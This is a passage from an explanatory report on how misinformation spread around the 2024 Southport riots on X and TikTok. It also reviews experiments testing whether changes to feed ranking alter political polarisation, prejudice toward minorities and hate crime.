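| 31 July | Disorder spreads to other towns, including Aldershot. |
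| 1 August | A judge allows the media to name Rudakubana. |
| 4 August | Rioters try to burn down a hotel housing asylum seekers near Rotherham. |
| 5 August | Meta designates the riots as a crisis under its own policy. |

The law restricted what the police could reveal about a suspect under 18. Because of hate crimes against Muslims, they discussed publishing his religious background, but they did not publish it. The parliamentary committee's report cites another committee's conclusion that this silence left "a vacuum where misinformation was able to grow".

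The riots continued after the police and then the media had corrected the false name. Some people may never have seen the correction. But by then prominent accounts were attacking Muslims and migrants in general, and correcting the killer's name did not address those attacks.

Posts speculating that the attacker was a Muslim, refugee or foreigner had an estimated 27 million impressions on X in the first 24 hours. By 9 August, false or unfounded claims about him had 155 million. An impression is one appearance of a post on a screen, so one person scrolling through 20 such posts adds 20 impressions. The false name had a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion people, but only about 420,000 views. Potential reach is a less useful figure because it adds up the followers of every account that used the name, most of whom never saw it.

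Large totals also need to be compared with everything else in people's feeds. Penn CSSLab's *What public discourse gets wrong about misinformation online* notes that posts by Russian trolls reached up to 126 million Americans before the 2016 election but made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their Facebook feeds. No comparable percentage is available for the Southport claims. Those claims probably made up a larger share of British feeds that week, since they concerned the country's biggest story.

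### The accounts that spread them

A few large accounts can start thousands of chains of shares at once. If 100,000 people see one post and 1.5% share it, that is 1,500 shares. If each share leads to 0.75 more on average, the total reaches 6,000. At 0.9, it reaches 15,000.

An account called "Europe Invasion" posted early on that the suspect was "alleged to be a Muslim immigrant", and the post got more than four million views. Andrew Tate, an online influencer, called the attacker an undocumented migrant. The far-right activist Tommy Robinson, who had 840,000 followers on X, wrote that Islam was more like a mental health issue than a religion of peace. Twitter had banned both men before Musk took over, and X let them back. Robinson's posts got more than 580 million views in the two weeks after the attack, according to Amnesty International's *UK: Technical Explainer on X's Recommender System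 and the 2024 Racist Riots* (2025). As the riots spread, Musk, who had one of the largest followings on the platform, wrote that "civil war is inevitable".

Connolly had fewer than 9,000 followers, but her post got 310,000 views, so people who didn't follow her must have seen it. Recommendations may have put it in their feeds, but so could shares by larger accounts. X initially decided that the post did not break its rules. A court later sentenced her to 31 months in prison for stirring up racial hatred.

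The false name also spread through X's list of trending topics and TikTok's "Others searched for" suggestions. TikTok's Ali Law told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025) that the software bases these suggestions on what people are searching for. Each suggestion can prompt more searches, which make the term look more popular. TikTok learned of the problem on 30 July, removed the suggestion that evening and blocked the search results the next day.

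### What X's ranker contributed

Amnesty International examined the code and weights that X published in 2023 and concluded that the company's design choices contributed to the harm. The weights favoured argument because a predicted reply counted as much as 27 likes. If X still used similar weights in July 2024, people who replied that the claim was false would have helped promote it. The code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by about four for their followers and two for everyone else. By mid-2024, subscribers did not have to prove who they were. Tate, Robinson and Musk all had the blue ticks that came with paid accounts.

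Amnesty International found nothing in X's ranking formula that assessed whether a post might cause harm, although X had separate filters for posts that broke its rules. It also argued that the large penalty for reports usually takes effect only after a harmful post has gone viral. This is partly mistaken, because X penalises predicted reports, so it could rank a post lower before anyone complained. But the penalty would have had little effect in the feeds of people who enjoy anti-Muslim posts, and they were probably the most likely to share them.

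The analysis gives good reason to think that X's ranker favoured such posts, but it can't show by how much. X had not updated the published weights since 2023 and had never released the trained model or its data, so outsiders can't reconstruct that week's feeds. Amnesty International acknowledges that people also use X more in a crisis and share more posts themselves. It wrote to X with questions in July 2025 and got no reply.

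That February, Wifredo Fernandez, X's senior director for government affairs, had told MPs that a team had worked around the clock and that X had met government officials immediately after the attack. He brought five examples of Community Notes, the corrections that users can add to posts, on posts by Robinson and Tate. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had found a note on only about one (0.1%) of 1,060 posts by five accounts, including Tate's.

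Fernandez also denied that X had profited, saying that advertisers often pause their spending during such events. X declined to tell MPs which advertisers had paused. The Center estimated that advertisements alongside certain right-wing figures' posts could have earned X £27,976 a day. Meta's representative told MPs that the company put its crisis protocols "into play immediately" in such cases, but Meta did not designate the riots a crisis until a week after the attack.

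### From the feed to the street

People used closed groups on Telegram and WhatsApp to coordinate the riots and incite violence, according to the parliamentary committee. Chats in these apps show messages in order of arrival, so engagement ranking played no part at that stage. Law told MPs that TikTok had also seen people coordinate elsewhere before bringing material onto the platform, and that television news and social media had reinforced each other.

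Public posts also helped to organise the riots, some from accounts created for the purpose. A ranker could have shown these posts to people outside far-right groups. But someone could also have heard the false claim from a neighbour and learned the time of a protest from a group chat. Ravishaan Muthiah of the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants warned MPs against blaming social media alone. He compared X to a carrier pigeon and asked, "would we blame the pigeons?" The comparison understates X's role because, unlike a pigeon, X selects which messages to deliver and influences how many people receive them.

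## What happens to political hostility when the ranking changes

Researchers have changed the ranking in ordinary people's feeds and then asked them about politics. These experiments can't show how the week of the Southport attack would have gone under a different ranking. Most of them took place in the United States and measured affective polarisation between Democrats and Republicans, but they are the closest large body of evidence on whether feeds change attitudes towards minorities.

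### Facebook and Instagram in chronological order

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave randomly chosen volunteers a reverse-chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one for three months around the 2020 US presidential election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

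Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that the change cut the share of uncivil posts on Facebook by almost half but raised the share from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. People also saw more political posts. They spent much less time on the two platforms and more on TikTok and YouTube, so some of them swapped one engagement-based ranker for another.

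None of this significantly changed affective polarisation, opinions on issues or political knowledge. The economist Cunningham (2023) puts the margin of error for affective polarisation at about 0.03 standard deviations, or 0.6 points on a feeling thermometer with a standard deviation of 20 points. Participants had used the new feed for about six weeks, on average, when they answered.

Cunningham argues that the total effect of social media could be large even though this effect is small. The experiment changed each participant's feed for a few weeks but left their friends' feeds alone, and he guesses that the total effect might be 10 or 20 times larger. If the experiment's true effect were 0.03 standard deviations, the total would be 0.3 to 0.6, compared with a rise of about 1.1 in American affective polarisation over 40 years. But he doubts that social media caused most of that rise, because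 the rise began about 20 years before social media existed and other countries have not seen a similar increase. From 1996 to 2012, polarisation also rose fastest among the groups least likely to be online.

### What Meta changed during the study

Facebook's emergency changes to its ranking after the election also affected this experiment. Bagchi and colleagues count 63 such changes and note that the 2023 paper did not report them. Using a different set of Facebook data, they found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% after election day. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The emergency changes, rather than Facebook's usual ranking, may explain a considerable part of that gap.

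In the study's defence, the measures were public knowledge. Meta's *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021) describes these "break the glass" measures and states that many stayed in place until the inauguration in January, after the experiment had ended. Guess and colleagues had also acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

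The criticism weakens the finding about untrustworthy content more than the one about polarisation. The first six weeks of the experiment ended in early November, so the average participant had spent most of them in the comparison before the drop that Bagchi's team measured. But the exact timing of most of the 63 changes is unknown. Cunningham adds that Facebook had sharply reduced partisan content before the experiment began, so the results may not apply to its ranker in earlier years.

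Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, but had no right to approve the results before publication, according to Courthouse News. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Guess and colleagues removed ranking from the feeds of people who already had it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also added it for people who didn't, without X's involvement. In July 2023 they recruited American X users, 76% of whom used the ranked "For you" feed, X's default, and 24% the chronological "Following" feed. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

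The table shows the effects in standard deviations. For the four measures of opinion, a positive number means a more conservative answer.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Criminal investigations into Donald Trump | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| War in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news opinions combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
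| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The effects of switching the algorithm on were all statistically significant except the last, but none of the effects of switching it off were. More than three times as many people started with the algorithm on as with it off, so the researchers would very probably have detected a reversal of 0.12 standard deviations.

People who switched to the ranked feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise policy issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration, crime and inflation. This is the closest the experiment comes to measuring attitudes towards minorities, but someone can think immigration is an urgent issue without disliking immigrants. None of the seven combined outcomes measured feelings about immigrants.

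Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry largely to the accounts people had started following. The ranked feed contained slightly more conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1% against 14.6%), more posts by political activists (27.3% against 21.5%) and far fewer by news organisations (11.3% against 26.7%). People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Switching the algorithm off had no such effect on whom people followed.

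Suppose X's ranker shows a man a post by an activist who writes about crimes by migrants, and he follows the activist. If he later switches to the chronological feed, he will still see the activist's posts because he follows the account. The same process could explain the null result on Facebook, where participants had used a ranked feed for years before the researchers removed it.

New follows probably don't explain the whole shift in opinion, though. Of the people who switched to the ranked feed, 11.7% followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. That is a small difference to account for a change in the whole group's average opinion. Some people may have kept opinions they had formed from posts they no longer saw.

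The two groups also differed from the start. People on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were slightly older, better educated and heavier users of X. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but people who want control over their feeds may also react differently to them. A better test would switch the algorithm on for a random group, then switch it off again for half of that group some weeks later.

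The shift in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, although the sample was too small to be sure. The shift also reflects what X's ranker favoured in the summer of 2023. A ranker that favoured liberal activists might have moved opinions the other way.

### Fewer hostile posts, or more

Switching a feed to chronological order changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the ranking of only one kind of post. Their final paper appeared in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

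The researchers built a browser extension that reordered X's ranked feed before the user saw it. A language model scored each political post from 0 to 8, giving one point for each of eight attitudes the post expressed, such as animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four points counted as hostile and made up 10.6% of the average participant's feed.

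In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users completed one of two parallel experiments. Each began with three days of ordinary use. For the next week, the first experiment pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group, and the second added hostile posts that matched participants' own politics. Each experiment had its own comparison group with unchanged feeds.

| Change to the feed | Hostile posts seen | Warmth towards the other party, out of 100 (95% confidence interval) |
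|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91% | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) |
| Hostile posts added | +23% | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |

The two results point in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts affect people's feelings. But both intervals almost reach zero, so the true effects could be tiny or about twice as large as the estimates. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 17 would have been hostile. The first change therefore removed roughly 15 hostile posts a day and the second added about four, yet the effects were similar in size. This may be chance, or each added post may have had a larger effect because the researchers matched the added posts to each person's politics.

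In surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness, and those who saw extra ones reported more. These differences had disappeared by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they guessed the study's purpose and answered to please the researchers.

Piccardi and colleagues detected no change in likes, reposts or time spent on X. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If that is typical of X, its ranker may promote hostile posts partly because it promotes political posts in general.

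### Five rankers on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer experiment with the same kind of browser extension. From September 2024 to February 2025, American volunteers using a computer saw either their ordinary Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or one of five alternatives. The final sample had 9,386 people.

| Ranker | What it did | Effect on affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
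|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
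| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics | −0.044 |

Together, the five reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100, because they felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Their trust in people in general rose slightly. Their support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side and knowledge of the news did not detectably change.

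The evidence for the drop in polarisation is weaker than the size of the sample suggests. The drop was only just statistically significant by the usual standard, and polarisation was one of ten main outcomes. If none of ten independent outcomes had changed, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one result this strong. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, although those who left did not differ significantly from those who stayed. The result is more credible because the researchers had committed in advance to combining the five rankers, and the estimates for all five showed a drop.

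Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by about 19 seconds on X. Diverse Approval was the exception on X, where it reduced use. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray says the team doesn't know why the platforms differed. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, notes that use fell on two of the three, despite the headline. He speculates that X had become so infuriating that people found the new feeds a respite. That would fit the earlier audit of Twitter, in which users wanted the ranker's political tweets less than those in the chronological feed.

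People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064) rankers accounted for most of this. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing and that posts contradicting people's expectations can be unpleasant. These rankers may also have displaced posts that people valued. The ranker that moved toxic posts down reduced polarisation without significantly affecting reported experiences. The "attacks on people's identity" that it moved down may have included some abuse of minorities, but the team measured feelings about political parties.

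### Why the results differ

Putting the effects on the same scale removes some of the disagreement. The chronological experiment on Facebook and Instagram could reliably detect only effects of about 0.032 standard deviations or more, so Stray's combined effect of 0.027 would probably have counted as "no effect" there.

The experiments also removed very different amounts of hostility. Each used its own definition, so the rows below are only roughly comparable.

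| Experiment | Hostile or uncivil share before | After | Detectable change in feelings between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues: fewer like-minded posts on Facebook | 3.15% | 2.81% | No |
| Guess and colleagues: chronological order on Facebook | about 3% | under 2% | No |
| Piccardi and colleagues: hostile posts moved down on X | 10.6% | about 1% | Yes, warmer |
| Piccardi and colleagues: hostile posts added on X | 10.6% | about 13% | Yes, colder |

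The first three rows suggest that a ranking change has to remove a lot of hostility to have a noticeable effect. The last row doesn't fit this pattern, because a small increase was enough. The kind of post may explain the difference. "Uncivil" on Facebook includes any rude remark, whereas Piccardi's team selected posts that attacked the other party or democratic norms. The chronological feed also had more politics and more untrustworthy sources, which could have offset the benefit of less abuse.

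Longer experiments did not find larger effects. The experiment with the largest measured change lasted a week, and its final survey came the day after it ended. Either such effects fade as people get used to a new feed, or ranking the most hostile posts lower works better than most of Stray's rankers. Affective polarisation may also be harder to change than opinions about current events, which would explain why X's algorithm changed views on Ukraine and Trump but not feelings about the parties.

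The platform matters as well. Political posts made up half of the ranked feeds that Gauthier's team recorded on X, but only 14% of what the comparison group saw on Facebook in 2020. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, from the same Meta project, reports that removing political ads for six weeks before the 2020 election had no detectable effect either.

Stray's team expects that polarisation would fall further if a platform used one of the team's rankers for everyone, because politicians and journalists would adapt their posts to it. That is plausible, but none of these experiments changed enough feeds to test it.

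### Ranking for agreement or accuracy

Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2026), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, compared rankings built for different goals. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, first voted on 72 short posts about six topics, including religion and the regulation of social media. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on these topics, read feeds of three posts and stated their beliefs again. The researchers chose the posts in one of five ways:

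- at random;
- by total engagement of any kind;
- by approval from the reader's own political side;
- by approval from both sides, known as bridging-based ranking;
- by how much the posts were expected to improve the group's accuracy.

Suppose 90% of liberals and 10% of conservatives approve of one post, and 60% of each group approve of another. Ranking by approval from the reader's own side shows a liberal the first post. A bridging-based ranker that scores each post by its lower approval rate gives the first post 10 and the second 60, so it shows everyone the second.

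Ranking by the reader's own side left people with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other method, yet they rated its posts as more insightful. Bridging-based feeds increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases. Feeds chosen for accuracy improved factual judgements compared with random and engagement-based ones. The experiment isolates the effect of choosing different posts, but participants saw only three posts on a survey page rather than scrolling for months, and the researchers measured their beliefs immediately afterwards.

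Promoting posts that both parties approve of also doesn't necessarily protect minorities. If most liberals and most conservatives in a country dislike Roma, a post insulting Roma could win approval from both sides and rise to the top. To prevent this, the ranker would have to count Roma as one of the groups whose approval a post needs. It would then need enough Roma users, and enough data about them, to estimate what they approve of.

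### The EU's feed without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act instead gives users an alternative to personalised ranking. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling. Profiling means automatically using personal data to assess or predict things such as someone's interests and behaviour. The law doesn't specify what should replace profiling, so a platform can show posts from followed accounts in chronological order, or the same popular posts to everyone. Researchers in India have tested a more drastic alternative, a feed of randomly chosen posts.

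The experiments give little reason to expect this option alone to reduce hostility. On Facebook, chronological order reduced incivility but raised the share of untrustworthy sources. On X, people who left the ranked feed still followed the accounts they had found there and held the opinions they had formed. For someone who avoids politics, a feed of generally popular posts could even be more hostile than a personalised one if angry posts are among the most popular.

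The option also helps only those who choose it. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* found that Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but that the heaviest users prefer the algorithm by 44% to 38%. Three-quarters of the people in Gauthier's experiment were using X's ranked default when they joined, although the chronological feed was one tab away.

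## Whether feeds change attitudes towards minorities

From February to December 2023, about 2 million users of an Indian app similar to TikTok got randomly chosen posts instead of a personalised feed. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) compared them with 6 million users who kept the ordinary feed. This is the largest experiment on how ranking affects hostility towards a minority, in this case India's Muslims. Its evidence is good on which posts people saw and shared, but much weaker on whether their attitudes changed.

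### A feed of random posts

Kalra calls the app TipTop to protect the company's identity. It has about 200 million users, who rarely follow one another or post anything. They mostly view greetings and religious posts, and forward the ones they like on WhatsApp. TipTop's ranker uses matrix factorisation, so it represents each user's tastes as a vector. For the treated users, engineers replaced this vector each day with a random one close to the average user's vector.

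Users had accepted terms of service that allow such tests but weren't told they were in one, so they couldn't adjust their behaviour to suit the researcher. The experiment also included people who would never volunteer for a study. Kalra analysed the first month of data for 231,814 active users of the Hindi version.

| Average per user in the first month | Personalised feed | Random feed | Change |
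|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on the app | 7.1 | 4.6 | −35% |
| Posts viewed | 247 | 211 | −14% |
| Toxic posts viewed | 18.8 | 13.8 | −27% |
| Toxic posts shared | 0.47 | 0.38 | −20% |
| Toxic posts shared per toxic post viewed | 0.040 | 0.047 | +18% |

The 27% drop came about equally from people viewing 14% fewer posts and from a fall of about 14% in the toxic share of what they viewed. The summary of a later talk in *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (Kalra, 2026) attributes the drop mainly to people more interested in toxic posts using the app less. In the first month, though, the lower toxic share contributed as much as the fall in posts viewed.

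The effect differed greatly between users. Kalra divided them into five equal groups by how toxic their feeds had been in December 2022, before the experiment. In the group with the most toxic feeds, the random feed cut views of toxic posts from about 38 a month to 19. In the group with the least toxic feeds, it raised them from about 10 to 13. Personalisation had been keeping toxic posts away from these users, and the random feed gave them a mix closer to the average.

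Kalra doesn't report results by religion. But if Muslims on TipTop tended to avoid anti-Muslim posts, many of them would have been in the group with the least toxic feeds. Switching off the ranker may then have shown them more abuse of their religion.

### Which posts counted as anti-Muslim

Software extracted the Hindi text from about 20 million posts, and Perspective, a Google tool, scored each text from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to drive someone out of a discussion. Kalra counted any text scoring above 0.2 as toxic. Most of the toxic posts that TipTop had classified as political were anti-Muslim, so she repeated the analysis using only political posts. Views and shares of toxic political posts also fell, mostly among people whose feeds had been the most toxic. The 27% figure, however, covers toxic posts of every kind, including sexist and homophobic ones.

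In Kalra's examples, the tool gave a toxicity score of 0.48 to a post accusing a Muslim tea seller at a Hindu temple of using urine, and 0.36 to a list of "thieves" in Bihar politics that didn't mention Muslims. A post warning that anyone who stays silent while his religion is under attack is already dead scored only 0.17, too low to count as toxic. When Hindi-reading students labelled a random set of posts by hand, agreement between their labels and the tool's was only 0.39 out of 1.

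The tool therefore catches some stereotypes, especially insulting ones. A polite warning that Muslim men marry Hindu women to convert them might score close to zero. The tool also can't score pictures without words. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2025) collected 1,326 AI-generated images and videos about Indian Muslims from public accounts on X, Facebook and Instagram, and documented how such images dehumanise Muslims or portray them as criminals. If similar pictures circulated on TipTop without captions, Kalra's figures would not include them.

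The result also depends on the toxicity cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.3, the random feed still reduced the toxic share of what people viewed, from 3.0% to about 2.9%. At 0.4, it raised that share slightly, from about 0.30% to 0.33%. So random feeds contained fewer mildly toxic posts but slightly more of the worst ones. Perhaps very few people want the worst posts, and the ranker had kept them out of nearly everyone else's feed.

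### Whether tastes drive sharing

Shares of toxic posts fell less than views of them, so people shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw. The 18% rise is based on an average of individual users' rates. Dividing total shares of toxic posts by total views of them gives a smaller rise, of about 10%. Over the same month, people shared a smaller proportion of posts in general.

Kalra concludes that people's existing tastes largely determine what they share. For example, a man who sends an anti-Muslim joke to his family's WhatsApp group every Friday can still do so if his feed offers him two such jokes a week instead of four. Users with random feeds also searched more, but only 0.004% of shared posts were found by searching.

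To measure how much the feed influences sharing, Kalra used this model:

toxic share of what a user shares = (toxic share of the feed)^θ × (user's taste for toxic posts)^(1 − θ)

Here θ is the feed's influence on what people share. At 0, people follow their own tastes whatever the feed shows them, and at 1 they copy the feed's mix. Kalra estimated θ at 0.16, so a 1% cut in exposure reduces toxic sharing by about 0.16%. If a user's taste for toxic posts is 10% and the toxic share of their feed drops from 10% to 5%, the proportion of toxic posts among those they share falls only to about 9%. The 95% confidence interval for θ runs from about 0.04 to 0.27, so the feed probably has some influence.

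The model assumes that tastes are fixed and that behaviour in December 2022 reveals them. But the average user had joined during 2022, and TipTop had been personalising their feed since then. If a man came to enjoy anti-Muslim jokes because of what the feed showed him in his first few weeks, the model treats that as his own taste. A month of random posts might not undo the change. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's algorithm shifted people's policy priorities, but switching it off did not shift them back.

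A better test would give random feeds to half of all new users from their first day and compare the two halves' tastes a year later. Kalra's experiment excluded everyone who joined after it began, but it does provide some evidence on whether exposure creates a taste for toxic posts. The people with the least toxic feeds saw about three more such posts a month and did not share detectably more of them, though three a month may be too few to change anyone's tastes.

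Kalra also used the model to simulate partly random feeds for people with a strong taste for toxic posts. When 60% of the feed was random, toxic sharing fell mainly because people chose to share fewer toxic posts, but when at least 80% was random, it fell mainly because they used the app less.

### What the survey measured

Kalra also surveyed 8,387 users, about half of them from the group with random feeds, and detected no difference in political attitudes after the intervention ended. The survey was large enough to rule out a change of 5 percentage points. In an earlier version of the paper, *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2024), Kalra had claimed greater precision, enough to rule out a 1-point change in an index of progressive opinion.

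These results concern whether the state should redistribute wealth, and whether out-groups should benefit from redistribution and affirmative action. A Hindu's views on these policies can differ from their feelings about Muslims. They can oppose affirmative action, for example, without disliking Muslims. Kalra also collected data on attitudes towards out-groups, but the paper gives no separate results for warmth towards Muslims or belief in stereotypes about them. Prejudice wasn't the project's original focus. The trial's registration, *Algorithmic Drivers of Behavior on Social Media* (Kalra, 2023), lists users' well-being and their willingness to pay for personalisation as survey outcomes.

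Even a good measure of prejudice might have shown no change, because the random feed removed only about five toxic posts per person in the first month. Piccardi's team, which did change how American partisans felt about the other party, removed roughly 15 hostile posts a day. TipTop was also a small part of most people's media use. Its users spent about seven hours a month on the app, while social media users in India spend an average of about 70 hours a month across all platforms.

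Among users whose feeds had been more toxic, those given random feeds reported spending more time on other platforms, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. If they saw similar posts there, their total exposure to such posts may hardly have changed.

### More contact between racial groups

Facebook's News Feed gave a lower rank to posts by friends from other racial and religious groups, which could matter if seeing such posts makes people less prejudiced.

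*Can intergroup contact on social media improve intergroup relations?* (2025) reports three studies with 646 participants. People who had more contact with other groups on social media were less prejudiced and behaved more positively towards those groups. This held both when the researchers compared people at a single point in time and when they followed them over time. But when the researchers changed the racial make-up of the accounts in participants' real Twitter feeds, they found no effect on attitudes or behaviour.

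The simplest explanation is that less prejudiced people seek out more contact. Seeing posts may also be too weak a form of contact. A white user who scrolls past a Black stranger's photo of his lunch does not get to know him, but the two might become friends if they argued about football every weekend.

The experiment could also have missed a small effect. Even if all 646 people had taken part, a simple comparison of two equal groups would have had a margin of error of about 3 points on a feeling thermometer with a standard deviation of 20. So the result doesn't rule out a modest benefit from showing people more posts by their out-group friends.

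### Hiding toxic posts

Hiding abuse might change people's estimates of how common discrimination is, even if their feelings about minorities stay the same. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* with a browser extension that hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. They analysed 664 American desktop users in two waves, during the 2024 election campaign and the following year. The extension used the toxicity classifier Perspective with a cut-off of 0.33, and reduced the toxic share of what people saw from 7.75% to 0.05%.

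The researchers described six situations involving discrimination based on characteristics such as race, gender, sexual orientation and age, and asked participants how often each occurs. Hiding toxic posts made little difference to the answers, even when the researchers counted only the situations relevant to a participant's own group. Beliefs about how often people are generous to others didn't detectably change either. But these questions measure beliefs about society, and someone can think discrimination is common whether or not they are prejudiced.

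Unexpectedly, the filter raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations relative to people whose toxic posts stayed visible. Before the experiment, 31% of participants had at least moderate symptoms of one or the other, and the filter raised that share by 12 percentage points. In one comparison group, the extension hid a similar proportion of posts at random and symptoms did not worsen, so the harm seems to have come from losing toxic posts in particular.

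Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter cut people off from others. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, although that estimate comes from only about 170 people. The harm was greater for people who saw more posts from ordinary users they were likely to know, rather than from public figures and organisations. Most of the toxic political posts that clearly took a side favoured the participant's own party, so hiding them may have left people feeling that fewer others agreed with them.

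For members of a minority, the filter could have both effects at once, for example by sparing a Muslim woman an anti-Muslim insult but also hiding her friend's furious reply to it. The effect on mental health did not clearly differ by ethnicity. But two-thirds of participants were white and the rest came from several ethnic groups, so the experiment can't show how the filter affected any one minority. The researchers suggest labelling toxic posts and letting each user decide whether to view them.

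### Leaving Facebook in Bosnia and Cyprus

In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who left Facebook for a week became less favourable towards other ethnic groups (Asimovic and colleagues, 2021, *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*). The researchers randomly assigned some users to deactivate their accounts around the July 2019 anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide, in which Bosnian Serb forces murdered thousands of Bosniak men and boys. The researchers had expected leaving Facebook to improve attitudes because many posts that week were about the war.

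The negative effect came from people whose offline social networks consisted mostly of their own ethnic group. Facebook may have been their main source of contact with other groups. A Bosnian Serb in a mostly Serb town who deactivates her account might lose touch with a Bosniak former classmate but keep hearing about the war from television and her neighbours.

*Replicating the effects of Facebook deactivation in an ethnically polarized setting* (Asimovic, Nagler and Tucker, 2023) repeated the experiment in Cyprus, which is divided between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. It found no detectable effect on ethnic attitudes overall, but in the part of the sample studied in 2021, the effect again depended on how ethnically mixed people's offline networks were.

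These experiments took people off Facebook entirely rather than changing only how it ranks posts, and they were too short to show the effects of years of use. But they suggest that leaving Facebook is not a reliable way to reduce prejudice.

### Repeated exposure to hate speech

The most direct evidence that hateful posts increase prejudice comes from a small experiment in Poland. In *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*, Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018) repeatedly showed hateful comments to some of their 76 participants. These participants then found hate speech less offensive than a comparison group did, and were more prejudiced towards the groups it attacked. In two larger surveys, people who often came across hate speech were less sensitive to it, and less sensitive people were more prejudiced.

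The proposed mechanism is desensitisation. A reader who is shocked by the first comment calling refugees vermin barely notices the fiftieth, and gradually comes to see refugees as people it is normal to insult. This could happen even if the reader never believes a false claim about refugees.

The surveys can't establish whether exposure or prejudice came first, since prejudiced people may also seek out hateful posts. The experiment can, but with 76 people it could reliably detect only a large effect, so its estimate may be too high. It also measured prejudice straight after concentrated exposure. In a real feed, hateful posts appear among unrelated ones and may be days apart, although a feed like those in the Instagram audits would be closer to the experiment's conditions.

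### The experiments compared

| Study | What changed | People studied | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalra | Random posts replaced personalised feeds | Hindi-language users of an Indian app | Opinions on redistribution and affirmative action | No detectable change |
| *Can intergroup contact on social media improve intergroup relations?* | Racial make-up of accounts in real feeds | Twitter users | Attitudes and behaviour towards other groups | No detectable effect |
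| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Extension hid toxic posts for six weeks | American desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit | Perceived discrimination | Little change |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | The same | The same | Anxiety and depression | Worse |
| Asimovic and colleagues | Users left Facebook for a week | Facebook users in Bosnia and Herzegovina | Regard for other ethnic groups | Lower |
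| Asimovic, Nagler and Tucker | Users left Facebook | Facebook users in Cyprus | Regard for other ethnic groups | No detectable effect overall |
| Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski | Repeated exposure to hateful comments | 76 people in Poland | Prejudice towards the groups attacked | Higher |

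## Whether social media leads to hate crime

Few people attack members of a minority, so an experiment on volunteers' feeds can't show whether ranking leads to violence. Economists have instead compared attacks in places with more and less social media use, or before and after a sudden change. Their studies of Germany, the United States and Russia suggest that social media can increase hate crime, mainly where hostility is already strong. But these studies estimate the effect of a whole platform, including its users' posts, their networks and the politicians they follow, and none of them separates out the effect of ranking.

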